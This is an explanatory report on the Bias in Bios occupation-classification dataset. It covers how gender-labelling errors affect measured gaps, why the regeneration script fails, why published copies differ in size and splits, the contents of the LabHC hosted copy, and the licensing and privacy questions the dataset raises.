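Unlike the swapping experiment, the gap depends on sorting people correctly into women and men. The table assumes the surgeon figures are exactly right and shows what a researcher would measure for 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, after some hypothetical labelling errors.

| Labelling errors | Women found | Men found | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
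| None | 54.5% | 71.0% | −16.5 points |
| 5% of each gender mislabelled at random | 58.4% | 70.9% | −12.5 points |
| 20 men whom the classifier misses, labelled female | 47.9% | 72.7% | −24.8 points |
| 20 women whom the classifier misses, labelled male | 63.2% | 69.4% | −6.2 points |

Random errors mix the two groups and pull their rates together. The women's rate moves much further because there are so few women. Mislabelling 5% of the men adds about 43 people to the surgeons labelled female, almost a quarter of that group. Random errors would therefore tend to hide the pattern across occupations, so they are unlikely to explain it.

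Gender errors are more troublesome when they occur in text that also confuses the classifier. Suppose a male surgeon's biography is merged with a female nurse's, and the combined text has more "she" than "he". The pronoun rule might label it female, while the occupation label, taken from the opening sentence, is surgeon. If the classifier predicts nurse, the test counts this as a failure to recognize a female surgeon. Twenty such cases among 1,000 surgeons would widen the gap by half, and with an error rate of 2%, a hand check of 20 random records would find no errors about two times in three.

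## How the dataset was released and copied

De-Arteaga and colleagues published a program that rebuilds the dataset from Common Crawl instead of the dataset itself. The program takes days to run on a large computer. Other people have since put ready-made copies of the dataset online. These copies differ in size and contents, and the published explanations don't account for the differences.

### The regeneration script

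The program is in a Microsoft repository called biosbias on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Microsoft Research's page for the paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues dates the release to 5 July 2019, about five months after the conference. The builders don't explain in the paper or the instructions why they released only code.

According to Microsoft's instructions, the user runs only recreate.sh, which does the rest. First, download_bios.py downloads the WET files from one crawl at a time and saves the biographies it finds. When all sixteen crawls are done, preprocess.py merges the results and adds a scrubbed version of each biography. It presumably also removes duplicates, since a biography that appears in two crawls can only be identified as a duplicate after the merge. The output is a single file, BIOS.pkl, in a format Python uses to save data.

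Microsoft estimates that each crawl takes about six hours on a machine with 64 processor cores, or four days for all sixteen. At that rate, an eight-core laptop would need about 32 days, or longer if the download couldn't keep up. If each crawl's compressed WET files were about as big as those of the August 2026 crawl (5.84 tebibytes), fetching them in six hours would require a connection of about 2.4 gigabits per second. Over a 100-megabit home connection, downloading all sixteen crawls would take about three months.

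Each record in BIOS.pkl is a set of named fields. For Nancy Lee, the invented nurse, the five fields in Microsoft's instructions would look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Nancy Lee's record |
|---|---|---|
| title | occupation label, after merging | nurse |
| gender | binary gender label | F |
| start_pos | length of the first sentence | 32 |
| raw | the entire biography | all three sentences |
| bio | the scrubbed biography | "_ graduated from Lehigh University…" |

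To test scrubbed text, researchers can use "bio" instead of cutting "raw" at start_pos. In *BIOS_sampled*, the scrubbed text also leaves out the first sentence, a step not described in the instructions. That table also has columns for the person's name and original job title, so the script's records may hold more than the five listed fields.

### Whether the script still runs

By October 2023, the script no longer worked without changes because it fetched its data from an address on Amazon's storage service that Common Crawl had closed to anonymous users. Nagel (2022), in *Introducing CloudFront as a new way to access Common Crawl data*, had told users outside Amazon's cloud to switch to a new address and warned that the old one would reject their requests. Tripathy (2023), in *Failing to download .wet.gz files*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, described trying to rebuild Bias in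 Bios with the script, which couldn't download even the list of WET files for a 2018 crawl. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl confirmed that a fix posted on the script's GitHub page was correct. Tripathy replied that it had solved the problem but didn't say whether the full run finished.

The download may well have been slow. A week later, Lindahl told the same thread that someone was sending Common Crawl about 70,000 requests per second, when about 1,000 was normal. One user downloaded 115 files in 80 minutes, with 27 failures, and later got almost nothing. Common Crawl splits a crawl into tens of thousands of files, and at that user's initial rate, 50,000 files would take 24 days. That week was unusually bad, but Common Crawl still warns on its status page that the server may reject bulk downloads, and advises people to keep retrying, at most once a second, until a request succeeds.

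A busy server could also change the result. The script needs the pebble package, which Microsoft's instructions say is for "multiprocessing with timeouts". A timeout normally makes a program abandon a job that takes too long. If the script then continues without the file it was working on, it loses every biography in that file and produces a smaller dataset. This is an inference from the instructions, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of two runs.

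The archive can also change. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the New York Times has pushed Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archives. If publishers succeed, later runs will miss any biographies on the removed pages.

### Four different sizes

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used the dataset to test a method for removing gender information from a classifier's numerical representations of text. Their version is smaller than the one De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. The French laboratory Laboratoire Hubert Curien (LabHC) uploaded the best-known hosted copy to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. That copy and the English data that Zhao and colleagues used differ in size from each other and from the other two versions.

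| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Total | Compared with published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 | 397,340 | |
| Zhao and colleagues | not given | not given | not given | 397,907 | +567 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 | 393,423 | −3,917 |
| LabHC copy | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 | 396,189 | −1,151 |

Zhao and colleagues call their English data the existing dataset and don't comment on the extra 567 biographies. Prost and colleagues' counts add up to the same total, so the two groups either shared a file or got matching results from separate runs. The extra biographies come from more than one occupation. Prost and colleagues have 87 more professors and four more rappers than the original paper reports.

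Ravfogel and colleagues explain in a footnote that the original had 399,000 examples, of which 5,557 "were no longer available on the web". That would leave 393,443, which is 20 more than they used. The numbers match if 399,000 was rounded from 398,980, but then they started with 1,640 more biographies than De-Arteaga and colleagues published, and they don't say where the extra ones came from.

The reason Ravfogel and colleagues give is also odd, because the script reads Common Crawl's stored copies, so it doesn't matter whether the original page is still online. They don't appear to have collected the pages some other way, since the instructions for their code, *nullspace projection*, start from BIOS.pkl, the script's output. Perhaps some of Common Crawl's files failed to download or hit the time limit, but that is a guess.

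LabHC describes its copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset as the Ravfogel version, which it says is slightly smaller than the original because 5,557 biographies were unavailable. But LabHC's copy has 2,766 more biographies than Ravfogel and colleagues report using, and only 1,151 fewer than the original paper reports. Its validation part is 7 biographies larger than the published one, so someone must have divided the data again rather than just deleting records from the published split.

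Ravfogel and colleagues probably did too. They say they follow the original split, and their proportions are the same (65%, 10% and 25%), but their code makes its own split files from BIOS.pkl. Two splits with the same proportions can put different people in the test set. If the splits were made independently, about 65% of the test biographies in one would be in the training set of the other. A classifier trained on one version and tested on the other would then have been trained on most of its test biographies.

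The new splits probably matter more than the missing biographies. The largest and smallest versions differ by 4,484 biographies, or 1.1%, too few to change a classifier's overall accuracy much. But the test split has only about 34 women rappers. If a classifier recognised 60% of all the women rappers in the dataset, its measured rate would typically differ by around 10 percentage points between two random test splits.

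This noise also affects summary scores. Ravfogel and colleagues square the TPR gender gap for each of the 28 occupations, average the squares, and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. With a classifier based on the language model BERT, their method lowered this score from 0.184 to 0.095. By a rough calculation from Prost and colleagues' counts, a classifier with the same 60% chance of recognising each person's occupation, regardless of gender, would still score about 0.04. Their improvement is far too big to be noise, but a later method that scores 0.085 on a different split hasn't clearly beaten 0.095.

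### What the LabHC copy holds

The LabHC copy is about 100 megabytes, roughly a millionth of what the script has to download. Its three columns are "hard_text", "profession" and "gender". It lacks the first sentence, start_pos and the scrubbed version, which are in Microsoft's record.

The rows on Hugging Face confirm that "hard_text" starts after the biography's first sentence. Most begin with something like "She received her Ph.D." or "He specializes in", and none of the first few dozen opens with a name followed by "is a" and the labelled job. A researcher who reads in the original paper that the classifier shouldn't see the first sentence, and so removes the first sentence of "hard_text", would therefore delete the biography's second sentence.

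The text in this copy still contains names and pronouns. Anyone who wants scrubbed biographies has to remove them, and because there is no name column, they have to work out which words are the person's first name. Two papers that report results on "scrubbed" text from this copy may therefore have removed different words.

The occupations are numbered from 0 to 27 in alphabetical order, from accountant to yoga teacher, so a nurse is 13, a professor 21 and a surgeon 25. Men are coded as 0 and women as 1. LabHC lists these codes, but not every related dataset uses them. For example, 3 means chiropractor here but dentist in a medical version from another group.

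The rows also show some of the problems with the text rules. One text labelled "poet" contains the biographies of three people, which can happen when a WET file loses a line break. Several health workers' texts list insurance plans, patient ratings or registry numbers in stock phrases, so they probably come from directories and not from the people they describe.

A few rows also suggest that the gender rule used titles as well as pronouns. In LabHC's copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the texts for one physician and one nurse have no pronouns, only "Mr." or "Ms." before the name, and their gender codes match those titles. A teacher with a typically male first name is coded female. That text has no pronouns either, but it mentions a school with "Ms" in its name, apparently short for "middle school", which the rule seems to have counted as a title. The missing first sentences could have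 contained pronouns, so these rows aren't proof.

### Versions made from the dataset

Other people have cut the dataset down or added labels to it. coastalcph's *medical-bios* has 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. For 100 of them, annotators also marked the words that justify the label, first to answer a question like "why does the text describe this person as a dentist?" and then "why a dentist rather than a nurse?" In the printed example, they marked "Dental Clinic" both times. Researchers can use these marks to check whether a classifier relies on the same words as people. The dataset's description mentions binary genders, but the printed examples have no gender field.

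LabHC's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify* has about 104,000 rows, with 100,000 for training and 2,000 each for validation and testing. LabHC doesn't explain on the dataset's page what the stratifying was meant to balance. If the test set keeps the full dataset's proportions, it has about seven rappers, probably including one woman or none, so it is too small to reliably compare a classifier's results for women and men in every occupation.

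*BIOS dataset* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2024) lists a version with an economic label, which sorts people into wealthy men, other men, wealthy women and other women. The catalogue entry doesn't define "wealthy" or make clear whether the word describes the person or the country they live in. Another version on Hugging Face, *bias in bios verified software devs only*, contains only software engineers and has a column called "ai_correct" in which every value is true. Someone apparently had an AI model check the occupation labels and kept only the biographies that passed.

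### What papers should report

Researchers now use the hosted copy as if it were the original. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed the biographies into the part of an image generator that processes prompts, and looked for differences in how it represented male and female biographies in each occupation. They report 257,478 training biographies in Bias in Bios and say they used its "hard text", which identifies the LabHC copy. The 2019 paper reports 892 more training biographies.

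Two undated pages for language models trained on the data, *RoBERTa-Bios* and *RoBERTa-Bios-biased*, are easier to follow because both name the LabHC copy and the columns used. The *RoBERTa-Bios-biased* page also states that the model's makers changed the balance of women and men in the training split, so readers should not mistake its results for results on the ordinary data.

A paper should name the copy and its version or download date, and give the number of biographies in each part. It should also say whether the split came with the copy and, if not, how to reproduce it. It should describe the text given to the classifier, including whether the first sentence was kept and, if the researchers scrubbed the text, exactly which words they removed. Someone who runs the script should also list any crawls or files that failed. These details would take only a few lines and would have settled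 most of the questions about the four sizes.

### Licences

LabHC publishes its copy under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the licence notice stays attached. LabHC says the original has the same licence. coastalcph chose a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. The same biography could therefore be in both collections under different terms.

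Neither licence determines who may copy that biography, because a licence can only pass on rights that the licensor has. Microsoft can license its script, and coastalcph can license its annotators' markings, but the text belongs to whoever wrote it or to their employer, unless they gave the rights away. Most of the people who wrote the biographies have no connection to these projects, so the MIT licence alone doesn't establish that a company may train a product on them. Copyright exceptions for research may still allow the copying, depending on the country.

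The script partly avoids this problem because Microsoft distributes only its own code. Each user still copies the text but doesn't have to pass it on.

### Privacy and the case for open copies

The biographies describe real people, most of them presumably alive. The LabHC copy has no name column, but names appear throughout the text, and some rows include phone numbers, work addresses or an email address. People put these details online so that clients and patients could reach them. They didn't agree to appear in a research dataset with a gender code assigned by a program. The teacher whose code was apparently based on a school's name has probably never heard of the dataset.

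Bansal and colleagues, who collected English biographies with the same method, removed identities and decided not to release the original texts because they were already available from Common Crawl. That availability is also an argument for releasing them, since a hosted copy reveals nothing that wasn't public. But anyone can search a 100-megabyte table in seconds, whereas finding a particular nurse's biography among billions of archived pages takes some effort. And if the nurse has her biography removed from Common Crawl's archives, new runs of the script will no longer find it, but copies already downloaded will still include it.

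There is still a good case for open copies. Few students or small research groups can run a 64-core machine for four days to get a test set, and a hosted copy gives everyone the same biographies even if the script breaks or the archive changes. It also lets outsiders check the labels. People found the poet with three biographies and the school called "Ms" because the rows are public.

Hosts could reduce the privacy risks by deleting phone numbers and email addresses, with almost no effect on the results, because a classifier doesn't need them to predict someone's occupation. Replacing names would also help, though it would change any experiment on the effect of first names, and people could still be found by searching for a distinctive sentence from their biography. For those who would rather not host the text, the dataset's builders could publish a digital fingerprint of each biography,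 a short code calculated from its exact wording. Anyone who ran the script could then check which of the 397,340 biographies they had.
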